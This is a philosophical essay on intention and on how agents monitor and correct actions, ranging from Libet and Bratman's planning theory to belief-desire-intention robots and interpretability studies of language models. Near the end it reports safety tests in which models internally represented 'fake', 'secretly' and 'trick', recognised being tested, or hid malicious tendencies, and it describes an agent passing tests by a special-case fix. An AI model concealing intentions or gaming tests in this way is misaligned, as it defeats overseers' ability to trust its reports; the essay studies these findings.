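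Even if Libet was right about how these movements began, starting an act is not the same as controlling it. Pacherie borrows Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and programming are the structuring causes that give the mouse this effect. Pacherie suggests that intentions are structuring causes too. Libet's participants had agreed to flex their wrists whenever they felt like it. If they had agreed to tap a foot instead, a similar fluctuation would presumably have moved the foot. Pacherie treats intentional correction as restructuring, which is necessary only when the first arrangement proves inadequate.

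A study by Zschorlich and Köhling seems to fit this picture. Andrea Dreßing (2015) explains in *Conscious Intentions: Do We Need a Creation Myth?* that they stimulated people's right motor cortex with a magnetic pulse that normally caused a twitch too small to see. When people had already formed the intention to move their left hand, the pulse produced a visible movement. The pulse triggered the movement, and the intention changed only its size. The result does not show that the intention had to be conscious.

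Pacherie's reply to Libet does not show that the intention itself does the controlling, either. An intention could structure what someone does while she is thinking about something else. But Pacherie uses "conscious" to mean that the information in the intention is available for reasoning, speech and high-level control, not that the intention comes with a particular feeling. In that sense of "conscious", when Libet's participants felt an urge matters much less.

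### Whether intentions exist in order to control action

Intentions could control action without having developed for that purpose. If automatic processes handle most errors, the errors left for intentions to correct may be too rare to explain why people have intentions. Pacherie answers that intentional control is more useful than this suggests, especially when people act together.

Opponents in a fight try to predict each other's moves while hiding their own, whereas people who are cooperating need both to predict each other and to be predictable. Pacherie describes three kinds of uncertainty that can make this harder. People may not know whether they want the same thing, how to do it and who should do which part, or how much of this they both know. Planning can settle some of these questions beforehand, but usually not all of them.

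Automatic processes help too. People synchronize with one another's rhythms, and seeing somebody perform an action can make the observer tend to do the same. But these processes don't always serve the shared goal. In Steve Reich's *Drumming*, the musicians have to play the same pattern out of sync, so they must resist synchronizing. People also can't keep track of what a large number of partners are doing, or rely on habits in an unfamiliar task.

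When such processes fail, people have to talk. Herbert Clark and his colleagues gave two people, Ann and Burton, the parts of a television stand and filmed them putting it together. At one point Ann suggests putting the screws in, then wonders whether they should be using other parts, and Burton thinks so because there are no screws. Through exchanges like this, they decide what to do next and make sure they agree. Pacherie argues that they could not do this without being aware of their own intentions and recognising each other's. She suggests that people may have developed conscious control because it helped them act together, and that conscious control of individual action could be a by-product.

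The television stand example shows that sharing intentions is useful now, but that use may not explain why people came to have intentions, just as noses did not evolve to hold up spectacles. Perhaps conscious intentions first helped people plan or control their own actions, and people only later began to talk about them. Pacherie offers her account as a complement to other accounts of why people have intentions, not a replacement.

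Pacherie, like Velleman, calls her account a "creation myth". Dreßing thinks a myth can ignore the laws of physics, but objects that Pacherie's account has to fit what we know about causes because it also gives conscious intentions a causal role in moving the body. Dreßing cites Libet's results and an argument from causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When Ruth pushes the door, events in her brain are enough to make her muscles contract, so it seems to make no difference that one of those events was also an intention.

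Pacherie replies that only her account of why people have intentions is speculative, and that her claims about what intentions do are empirical. She also rejects Dreßing's suggestion that accounts like Bratman's avoid the problem by dealing only with relations between mental states. If someone's intention to go to London leads her to intend to buy a ticket, events in her brain might seem sufficient to explain that too. Pacherie doesn't claim to have a new solution, but she favours Dretske's view that physical triggers explain why a movement happens at a particular moment, while mental states explain why it is that kind of movement. She says this view still needs a good deal of development. But the argument from causal closure would count equally against beliefs and desires, so it gives no reason to credit them instead with the control that Pacherie attributes to intentions.

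Dreßing's criticism leaves the story about joint action largely untouched, although that story depends on intentions having a causal role. If Burton says that he will hold the crossbar, Ann can let go only if his intention makes it likely that he will hold it. But someone could reject everything that Pacherie suggests about the origin of intentions and still accept that they have a causal role, for example that Ruth's intention made her push the door.

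## Thermostats, and programs that store intentions

Turning a thermostat's dial changes how the heating behaves, much as a change in Ruth's intention changes what she does at the door. Few people would conclude that the thermostat acts intentionally. If monitoring and correcting towards a reference state are not enough for that, we need to say what else intentional action requires and whether a program could have it.

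### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that some machines have purposes in much the same sense as animals. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a goal.

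Rosenblueth and his co-authors deliberately ignore what a thing is made of and look only at how it and its surroundings affect each other. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if we can interpret it as aiming at a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to something else, as when a torpedo reaches a ship. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, that is, if the remaining distance from the goal determines what the thing does next. The rule for correcting a reach is an example.

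Strictly, then, negative feedback defines only the teleological class. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to use any signal from the frog on the way, but Rosenblueth and colleagues still call the strike purposeful. They add that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but the strike meets this requirement only if signals from before it count as feedback.

They do not think that every machine has a purpose. A roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not aim at any final condition. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but that person can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have a purpose, because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

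The comparison with people is closest when control fails. Patients with damage to the cerebellum may swing a glass of water more and more widely as it nears their mouths, until the water spills. A machine can also overshoot its target by more each time, as Ruth's hand would with a gain above 2.

A thermostat fits the 1943 definitions awkwardly, because whether we find a purpose depends on where we draw the object's boundary. The thermostat alone only switches a supply of energy that remains outside it, so its behaviour counts as passive, like a bird's soaring. If we treat the thermostat and the boiler as one object, the behaviour counts as active and teleological.

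### Taylor's objection

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that on this definition of behaviour, a static object, such as a boulder in a stream, behaves if the things around it move. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the boulder supplies no energy and corrects nothing, so it has no purpose.

Taylor had a more serious worry about how anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo's goal might be to get close to the ship, to touch it or to destroy it. Its movements fit all three, and we choose destruction because we know what navies want. A goal also need not be an object in the surroundings, since a knight can search for the Holy Grail even if there is no Grail. Taylor then proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief, perhaps tacit, that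 the behaviour will help to satisfy the desire.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the essay. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering the car instead of a human driver.

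If we want to explain only how the car keeps following the man, perhaps it makes no difference. But a human driver might recognise the man as his brother and stop, or see a police car and decide to wait until dark. To find this difference, we have to change more than the man's position. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, says that critics such as Taylor objected mainly to treating the system as a black box and to the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. The example of the car suggests that the critics were right about the black box, because two systems can make the same corrections for very different reasons, and we can see this only when the reasons change.

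### A thermostat, a torpedo and a spider

A thermostat meets Frankfurt's definition of purposive movement, if heating a room counts as a movement. When an open window cools the room, the boiler comes on to compensate, and the open window alone doesn't explain why it does. The same is true of a torpedo whose rudder turns to correct for a current. But in an action, the agent must do the guiding, and a thermostat has nothing apart from its mechanism that could be the agent.

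The torpedo presumably fails for the same reason, but this is less certain because Frankfurt doesn't explain when a mechanism's activity counts as the agent's own. We can say that the spider acts and the torpedo does not, but we can't derive this from his account.

Bratman's conditions give a clearer result, since a thermostat doesn't meet them. Its setting stays the same until somebody turns the dial, but the setting doesn't *resist* reconsideration, because the thermostat never considers another temperature. It therefore doesn't need a state that settles a question. The same is true of a torpedo that only steers towards the nearest source of noise.

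On Velleman's theory, an intention moves the agent to make it true. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that some control devices predict, as a cat does when it runs towards where a mouse is going to be. A torpedo of this kind might also forecast its own path, and so might seem to come closer to Velleman's conditions. But if it forecast a miss, it would change course and make the forecast false.

| System | Frankfurt: guidance by the agent | Bratman: a commitment that shapes planning | Velleman: an expectation that the agent fulfils in order to understand itself |
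|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails, since it has no agent apart from the mechanism | Fails, since it has no options to settle | Fails, since it expects nothing of itself |
| Homing torpedo | Probably fails, for the same reason | Fails, since it makes no plans | Fails, even if it predicts its path |
| Spider | Passes for action, but not for intentional action | Presumably fails | Presumably fails |

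### Programs built on Bratman's theory

In the late 1980s, computer scientists began designing programs around Bratman's account of planning. These belief-desire-intention programs keep separate records of the state of the world, the outcomes worth bringing about, and the actions the program has committed to.

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, describe a simple world for testing such programs. A simulated robot moves around a grid and earns points by taking tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. The objects appear and disappear as it goes. Suppose that the robot has settled on filling a hole in the east when another opens in the west. A typical program would run through this loop:

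1. Perceive: register the tiles, holes and obstacles now on the grid.
2. Update beliefs: record that there is a new hole in the west.
3. Generate options: list filling the western hole, and picking up a second tile on the way east.
4. Filter the options by current intentions: set aside the western hole, which conflicts with going east, and keep the second tile.
5. Adopt a plan: work out a route to the eastern hole that passes the second tile.
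6. Execute a step: move one square.
7. Check for success or impossibility: drop the intention if the eastern hole is full or has vanished.
8. Decide whether to reconsider: either keep the intention and return to step 1, or first weigh all the options again, including the western hole.

A thermostat needs only some version of perceiving, comparing and executing. Bratman's theory adds the steps in which an earlier choice restricts what the program considers next.

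Bratman worked out the filtering step with David Israel and Martha Pollack in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). While a program deliberates, some of its options may disappear or lose their value. A filter saves time by excluding options that conflict with current plans, without weighing their merits. But a program that always did this would miss even the best opportunities when they conflicted with its plans, so the filter has an override, which lets an option through if it looks important enough on a quick inspection.

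Suppose that deliberating takes the robot five units of time, in which it could have earned 10 points. It should carry on east if switching to the western hole would gain it 8 points, but reconsider if switching would gain it 20. Bratman calls the first a "not-worth-it" case and the second a "worth-it" case. Deliberation would lead the robot to switch in both, but only in the second would switching gain more points than the robot lost by deliberating.

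Like a person, the robot cannot work out the gain from switching every time, so it uses a rough test, such as whether the new hole is worth at least 15 points more than the old one. This test will sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, the robot should switch to a hole that is worth 12 points more and lies on the next square, but the override would not trigger.

Such a rule resembles a person's habits of reconsideration, but Bratman suspects that the two should be judged by different standards. He conjectures that a designer may be free to judge a program's rules only by their overall results. He doesn't accept this without restrictions for reflective people, who can ask why they should stick to a plan when it will do no good. The loop has no step where the robot could ask that about its own override.

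### Intention as a persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave commitment a formal definition in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They build intentions out of persistent goals. An agent has a persistent goal *p*, relative to a reason *q*, if it believes that *p* is not yet true, has the goal that *p* will become true, and will keep this goal until it believes one of the following:

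- *p* is true;
- *p* will never be true;
- *q* is false.

For the robot, *p* might be that the eastern hole is full and *q* that filling holes earns points. The robot drops the goal if it believes that the hole is full, that the hole has gone for good, or that filling holes no longer earns points. Because only its beliefs matter, it also drops the goal if it wrongly believes that it has succeeded. An intention to fill the hole is then roughly a persistent goal of having filled it while believing that the robot was about to do so. The belief requirement excludes cases in which the robot knocks a tile into the hole by accident.

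This definition separates the robot from the thermostat. The thermostat's setting stays at 20 degrees after the room reaches that temperature, and the thermostat keeps signalling for heat if the boiler breaks. Nothing it registers about success or failure can cancel the setting.

The definition also excludes foreseen side effects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may expect pain, but she has no persistent goal of suffering it.

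Cohen and Levesque's account handles better opportunities less well. Bratman's theatre-goer may reasonably give up the play for a good enough concert, although he could still see the play and still wants to. Cohen and Levesque can allow for this by making the reason, *q*, "nothing much better has turned up". But then the agent has to keep checking whether *q* is still true, which again raises the question of how often it should reconsider.

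### Bold and cautious robots

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, examined this question in a simplified Tileworld. Their "bold" robots finished the current plan before reconsidering, while their "cautious" ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold robots generally did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious robots spent much of their time reconsidering. Cautious robots could do better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because a bold robot might keep heading for a hole that had disappeared.

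In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld. Her robot earned more for filling a hole with tiles of a matching shape, could carry several tiles at once, and burned fuel faster the more it carried. It could also stockpile tiles or go for fuel, so it had more to deliberate about. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran 51 trials of each combination, and each trial lasted 80,000 times as long as the robot took to move one unit of distance.

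The most committed robot did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The evidence for a difference was strongest at a rate of 20, where the t statistic, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation in the scores, was 7.00. The difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world (t = 1.12) or the fastest (t = 0.71). Scores varied greatly in the slowest world because the robot could sometimes complete every task, and both robots did very badly in the fastest.

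Pollack explains why commitment was most useful at intermediate speeds. In a slow world, few new options appear and the robot has plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, more options appear and the robot has less time to consider them, so it helps more to ignore some. But missing an opportunity also does more harm, because the robot can complete only a small share of its tasks and each one matters more.

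Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no speed at which the least committed robot performed best. The two experiments used different tasks and somewhat different notions of filtering, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point in either direction, changing a robot's level of commitment further had little effect.

These results support Bratman's claim that stability is useful to agents who need time to think. The comparison is also cleaner than any between people could be, because the experimenter can change the strength of a commitment and leave the rest of the program alone. But a program could benefit from a stored commitment whether or not we should call that commitment an intention.

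### What the robot has and what it may lack

The robot meets Bratman's standards fairly well. Its stored goal leads it to look for means, excludes some options and persists through some new information. Two robots with identical beliefs and scoring rules could settle on different holes of equal value, and each would go around an obstacle to reach its own. A reductionist could suspect that settling on the office had also strengthened one of Ruth's desires, but an engineer can rule out a similar change in the robots by inspecting what they have stored.

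Functionalists hold that a state is an intention because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. On that view, if Bratman has described the role of intentions correctly, the robot has simple intentions. A critic could answer that Bratman defines intention by norms as well as regularities. If Ruth double-books an afternoon, we can criticise her as irrational, but if the robot adopts two incompatible plans, we look for a bug. Stone's view that intentions exist to make action coherent would explain why the robot's plans were defective, but it would not settle whether the robot itself was at fault.

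Other critics say that the robot has no goals of its own. The same problem arises with simpler machines. *The Things We Do* presents a car's cruise control as an example of purposeful behaviour, but the driver chooses the speed. The philosopher Hans Jonas, an early critic of Wiener's approach, made a similar point about pilots. Someone who steers a vessel has a purpose beyond staying on course, such as getting home. A control device that takes over the steering keeps the vessel on course, but it doesn't supply the purpose of the trip.

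A functionalist can distinguish a goal's origin from its current owner. In Frankfurt's example, Jones could act on a purpose that Black had planted in him, and people don't choose to get hungry. So the fact that programmers gave the robot its goals does not show that it lacks intentions.

The critics have a better point if they mean that the robot's goals are too few and too simple. The driver who was running late gave up surprising his friend because he also cared about not endangering people. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that feedback explains how a system steers towards a target once it is active, but not which of several targets matters at the moment. He imagines a program that assists someone throughout the day. It receives a critical warning from the person's work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the person has not moved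 for hours. The warning should come first, unless the messages say that a child is on the way to hospital.

Ferreira adds that storing an intention, as belief-desire-intention programs do, doesn't determine when to act on it. His proposal is theoretical and reports no experiments, but the example shows something that Tileworld leaves out. Tileworld's designers have already converted everything that matters into points, so the robot can weigh a stockpile against a hole but never has to work out whether either is important. A functionalist could accept this and say that richer intentions need richer goals. The difference between Ruth and the robot would then be one of degree, which seems reasonable if the only thing missing is giving up a goal for the sake of others.

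Velleman would look for a drive towards self-understanding. The robot may predict that it will soon be in the east, and the prediction may come true because it intends to go there, but it doesn't go there in order to make sense of its own behaviour. A programmer could deduct points whenever the robot did something that its stored plan failed to explain, but this probably wouldn't produce curiosity or self-awareness, to which Velleman traces the will. He would have little reason to exclude a program that really had both. Those who agree with Ally that people can act intentionally without such a drive will not count its absence against the robot.

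Jonas also denied that machines have anything at stake. A living thing has to keep taking in food and rebuilding itself to exist, and he thought this gives it a goal of its own, to stay alive. A thermostat, by contrast, goes on existing whether the room is warm or freezing.

Pollack's robot has to keep up its fuel, and presumably earns nothing more if it runs out. But the fuel is only a number in the simulation, and the program doesn't use it to maintain itself. The next trial can begin with a full tank whatever happened in the last one. Jonas could fairly say that the simulation models need but contains nothing that has needs.

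The functionalist can grant that and ask why it matters to intention. A spider has a great deal at stake in where its legs take it but presumably makes no plans, while the robot has plans but nothing at stake. Jonas's condition seems to be the relevant one for deciding which of them can be harmed. To make it a condition of intending as well, he would have to explain what a plan can do for a creature with something to lose that it cannot do for the robot.

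## How language-model agents monitor and correct what they do

An engineer can look inside Pollack's robot and find the record that holds its current commitment. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again. It may have no record like the robot's. Training adjusts the numbers in the model until it continues texts well, and nobody designs any part of it to hold intentions, so if something in the agent functions as an intention, researchers have to find it.

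### From failing tests to a repair

Suppose an online shop delivers free on orders of £50 or more and charges £5 on smaller ones. Two of the 40 automatic tests of its software fail. In one, a customer who spends exactly £50 has to pay for delivery. In the other, a customer orders goods worth £55, gets 20 per cent off and so spends £44, but pays nothing for delivery. A programmer asks an agent to repair the software without changing the tests. The run might go like this:

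1. Instructions: the program that surrounds the model gives it the request and a list of possible actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running the tests.
2. Written plan: the model writes that it will find the delivery rule, correct it and run the tests again.
3. Action: the model opens the file, sees that delivery is free on orders of "more than 50", and changes this to "50 or more".
4. Result: the surrounding program makes the edit, runs the tests and adds their output to the text that the model reads. One test still fails.
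5. Comparison: the model writes that the discount test should pass but doesn't, so the delivery rule was only part of the problem.
6. Next action: the model reads the file again, sees that the software checks the total before taking off the discount, and reverses the order. All 40 tests pass, and the model reports that it has finished.

The first edit went exactly as the model had specified, but it didn't fix the software. Similarly, Ruth pulled the door as she intended, but it stayed shut because it opened inwards.

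As with Taylor's torpedo, the corrections in a single run fit more than one goal, so it isn't obvious which goal the agent was correcting towards. It could also have made all 40 tests pass by adding a special charge for orders of exactly £44, but the shop would then have kept giving free delivery to other customers who should have paid.

### Three places for an intention

A present-directed intention to repair the software could be in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes), in the written plan, or in the surrounding program.

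| Place | Reference state | What compares | What corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | An internal representation of a coming word or of the finished repair | Later calculations that draw on this representation | A change in the words the model produces next |
| Written plan | The sentence about what the repair should achieve | The model, as it reads the plan together with the test results | The model's next edit |
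| Surrounding program | A stored rule that no test may fail | Ordinary code that counts the failures | The program sends the model back to work, and the model has to find the repair |

Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out in *Position* that language models are stateless, meaning that a model has no access to earlier exchanges unless their text is included in its input. How well an agent sticks to a decision therefore depends partly on how its user or the surrounding program saves and shortens that text.

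This is a reason not to look for a long-lasting intention in the activations alone. But a present-directed intention only has to last as long as the act, and while a model processes a single piece of text, it can use what it computed at earlier words.

### Aiming at a rhyme

Verse is a good place to look for such short-lived states, because a poet may need to know how a line will end before starting it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the experiment in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model might add "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen the rhyme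 first and written towards it.

The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When this representation was active, the second line was likely to end in "rabbit", and suppressing it made that ending unlikely. The representation also influenced the words leading up to the end of the line.

Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in a range of models, including some with only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Adding a pattern to the activations at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They could manipulate a model's answer to a question in the same way.

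These results pass the test for guiding because, with the same text so far, a different internal state led to different words along the way as well as a different ending. They are weaker evidence of monitoring, since a model could aim at a rhyme in advance and never check whether the line was leading to it, just as the snake strikes too fast to use any signal from the frog. Researchers could test for monitoring by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and seeing whether the remaining words still led to "rabbit".

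### Williams's five criteria

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, a preprint whose abstract appears on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams asks whether states like these are intentions. He takes five features of intentions from the philosophical literature, drawing on Bratman for commitment and planning, and looks for them in two kinds of internal state, one of which is the representation of an upcoming word, such as "rabbit".

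The other is the function vector, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd, Li and colleagues, describes as a state that makes a model perform a certain kind of task. A model that has read the pairs "arrive, depart" and "small, big" will answer "common" with "rare". If researchers extract the state responsible and add it while the model reads a single word in a new setting, the model will produce that word's opposite too.

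| Feature | What it means | Williams's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to bring something about, rather than to describe how things are | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | Intentions can concern the next second or a retirement decades away | Fairly strong, but it is unclear how far ahead the states reach |
| Abstraction | Intentions can be as exact as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job | Fairly strong, but it is unclear how abstract the states can be |
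| Commitment | An intention settles on one option and resists reconsideration | The weakest point |
| Planning | An intention prompts the choice of means and rules out conflicting intentions | Fairly strong, mainly for the rhyming words |

Whether the two candidates have a directive function depends on what counts as a function. If a state has a directive function whenever it helps to produce a certain kind of behaviour, both seem to qualify. On a stricter view, a state has a function only if it exists because of what it does, as hearts exist because they pump blood. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the next word in texts that people have written. A state that arose because it helped with those predictions may steer the model's own output only as a side effect. Williams also points out that the same state may play a more descriptive role while the model is processing a request,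 before it produces any output.

Ward (2026) proposes a standard that depends less on a state's history. On this account, we should call a directive state a representation because doing so helps explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. This standard, which resembles Frankfurt's definition of purposive movement, suggests that the rhyming case would be more convincing if the model still reached "rabbit" after a disturbance.

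On the question of commitment, Williams concludes that the model's states at the end of the first line bias the outcome but don't determine it. The model represented "grab it" and "habit" as well as "rabbit", and all of these representations influenced what followed. A language model also usually picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it gives the possible words, so a line that usually ends in "rabbit" will sometimes end in "habit".

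The player of Bratman's two linked video games is in a similar position, since he tries to hit both targets but may intend only to hit one or the other. By the same reasoning, the model would not intend to end the line with "rabbit", but it might intend to end it with a rhyme.

An agent may get some of its commitment from what it writes. Once the model has written "starving", that word stays in the text, and "habit" fits less well than before. A coding agent that writes "take off the discount before checking the total" has picked one repair out of several, and it rereads that sentence at each later step. Williams considers only candidates inside the model, so his conclusion doesn't cover commitment that comes from the text. But a written plan meets only half of the requirement, because it settles on an option but doesn't stop the model from writing a different plan at the next step without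 having learned anything new.

The favourable verdict on abstraction also needs some qualification, because the most abstract state in a model may not be the one that controls what it does. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found that models have abstract representations of relations such as being opposites, but that these do not drive performance on tasks of this kind. Function vectors drive it instead, and they depend on different parts of the model.

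*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports a similar gap between representing a user's intention and acting on it. People told a model about something they had made, such as a birdhouse, wanting either praise or criticism. In the small model that Kwon examined most closely, a simple classifier could tell from the activations, without error, which one the person wanted. But when people wanted only praise, the model withheld feedback in just 65 per cent of cases. Strengthening a closely related pattern in the activations raised this to 98 per cent. Three of the six models in the main comparison had a clear gap of this kind. Although the study concerns users' intentions, the same caution applies to a model's own goals, because finding a representation of a goal in a model does not show that the model acts on it.

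### Disowning a word

Even if a state such as "rabbit" can serve as a reference state, something has to compare it with what the model does. Lindsey (2025) looked for such a comparison in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted a random word as its answer. For the sentence "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", the inserted word might be "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically, and correctly, called such answers accidents.

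In other trials Lindsey also altered the model's activations. The pattern for "bread", for example, is the activations just before the model answers a request to talk about bread, minus the average for 100 other words. While the model was reading the sentence, Lindsey added the pattern for the inserted word before the model reached that word. The model then became more likely to claim that it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. It stated the reason confidently in one example, but withdrew its bizarre explanation in another.

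Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. He tried several strengths of injection at layers, or stages of calculation, throughout each model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer disowned the word. Lindsey measured how far injecting the matching pattern lowered the rate of disowning, compared with injecting nothing or injecting an unrelated concept, whichever gave the lower rate. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, but many of the other models also showed some.

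Lindsey found no similar effect when he added the pattern after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, so a general inclination to talk about bread doesn't explain why the model accepted the word. He also checked whether the model could still repeat the original sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't overwritten it.

Lindsey thinks the model uses an earlier prediction of what it was going to say, instead of reprocessing the sentence to work out what it would have said. He suggests that attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information forward from earlier words, may compare the word in the answer with this prediction. Because the prediction of an assistant's next word also produces that word, it resembles an intention as Velleman describes it, an expectation that makes itself true.

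The injection may instead have made the sentence about the clock seem connected with bread, so that "bread" became a sensible answer to it. The model's ability to repeat the sentence doesn't rule this out, since a person who associates clocks with bread could repeat it too. Lindsey allows for such intermediate cases, in which the model draws on something between the bare text and a finished prediction.

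If he is right, the experiment contains two of the three things we are looking for. The earlier activations supply a reference state, and some later calculation compares the answer with it. But nothing corrects the answer, and the comparison happens only when somebody asks. By contrast, Ruth noticed without being asked that the door was shut, and she pushed it. Checking a word against a prediction also falls short of checking an act against a prior intention. People playing word-association games blurt out words they hadn't planned to say, yet they can still tell their own answers from somebody else's.

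The invented explanations resemble the reports of William James's patients, who were sure they had raised their numb arms. In both cases, the subject claims to have acted on an earlier state, but that state did not produce the claimed action.

Lindsey warns that this kind of self-knowledge is highly unreliable and depends on the context. In a separate test, he told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the production models wrongly reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The most effective layer in this test was about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, but injecting there had no effect on whether it disowned words. The most effective layer for changing that was just past the middle. Lindsey infers that models have several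 narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability to examine themselves. He adds that he used few different prompts, that the patterns he injected may mean more to the model than the single word, and that models never encounter such injections in training.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a 2026 draft, raises this last kind of worry about a more general method, which is to find an internal state, check whether it plays the role of a belief, a desire or an intention, and classify it accordingly. The draft argues that "ecological worries" undermine the use of the tools in standard cases. Lindsey's injections are open to such a worry because a mechanism that responds to a pattern forced on the model might do something else, or nothing, in ordinary use.

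### Words the model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, have a way of reading activations without adding anything to them. They estimate how a small change in the activations at one position in a text would change the model's final layer there and at later positions. They then average over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

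Here h(t) is the activation at position t in some layer, and h_final(t′) is the final state from which the model produces its next word at position t′. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into scores gives a list of words that the activation disposes the model to output, now or later, though it may never output them.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done" as it counted. Neither word was in the request or the answer. When the model read buggy code, the list indicated that it had recognised the bug. When the researchers inserted text that went against the model's preferences, "BUT" appeared in the list. This fits Lindsey's finding that models can tell inserted words from their own. Both studies come from Anthropic, but they use different methods.

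"Halfway" and "done" look like a record of progress, as one would expect if the model were monitoring the count. To show that this record controls the counting, one would have to replace "halfway" with "done" and see whether the count stopped early. When the model failed to suppress a thought that the researchers had told it not to have, the word "damn" appeared, which looks like monitoring without correction. Lindsey found something similar when he told models not to think about aquariums while they wrote an unrelated sentence. The models represented aquariums less strongly than when he told them to think about them, but still slightly above the normal level.

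Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed these sayable states as a group. The model could still understand its input and write fluently, but it performed poorly on more complex internal reasoning. This resembles Buehler's distinction between processes that a central executive system guides and those that run without it, although Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has everything such theories attribute to the brain.

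The same method shows that an agent's written plan can leave out states that affect the agent's actions. In safety tests, the lists included words about leverage, manipulation and panic even when the model's output did not express such thoughts explicitly. Sometimes they included "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised that it was in a test. When the researchers removed these representations, previously hidden malicious tendencies could appear. In a model that had learned to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

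A coding agent might likewise write that it will correct the delivery rule while its activations favour the special charge for orders of £44. The sentence would then be a poor guide to the reference state. But a written plan can influence an agent even if it misdescribes the process that produced it, because the model rereads the plan before its next action. We can check this influence by changing one sentence of the plan, and nothing else, and seeing whether the next edit changes. Even if the original plan was accurate, the edit might stay the same because the activations would have produced it anyway.

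Some evidence suggests that what a model would say about its conduct and what governs that conduct can share a basis. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had implanted. This result is compatible with the safety tests, in which reports and conduct diverged, because it does not show that the two always share a basis.

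### Correcting mistakes without outside help

The agent in the delivery example found its mistake because a test still failed. If the agent had only reread its edit, it might well have approved the edit, which fitted its belief about what was wrong. A check that relies on the same mistaken belief as the action is unlikely to find the error.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports that in earlier studies, models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. Their plans also got worse when they critiqued the plans themselves, but improved when reliable outside checkers did.

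Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. They gave each task to the models in ordinary language but judged every action against a formal description that the models never saw. They ignored the models' written reasoning because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In the offline version, a model had to produce a whole plan at once, while in the online version an agent acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time.

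The best combination of model and method solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks offline but only 40 per cent online, although the online version should have been no harder. An online agent could read the task, work out a whole plan as in the offline version, and then carry it out. It also had enough moves to check its work. If the shortest solution took 10 actions, the agent had 30 moves, so it could use 4 to read the task, 10 to inspect the situation once before each action, 10 to act and 1 to declare that it had finished, and still have 5 left.

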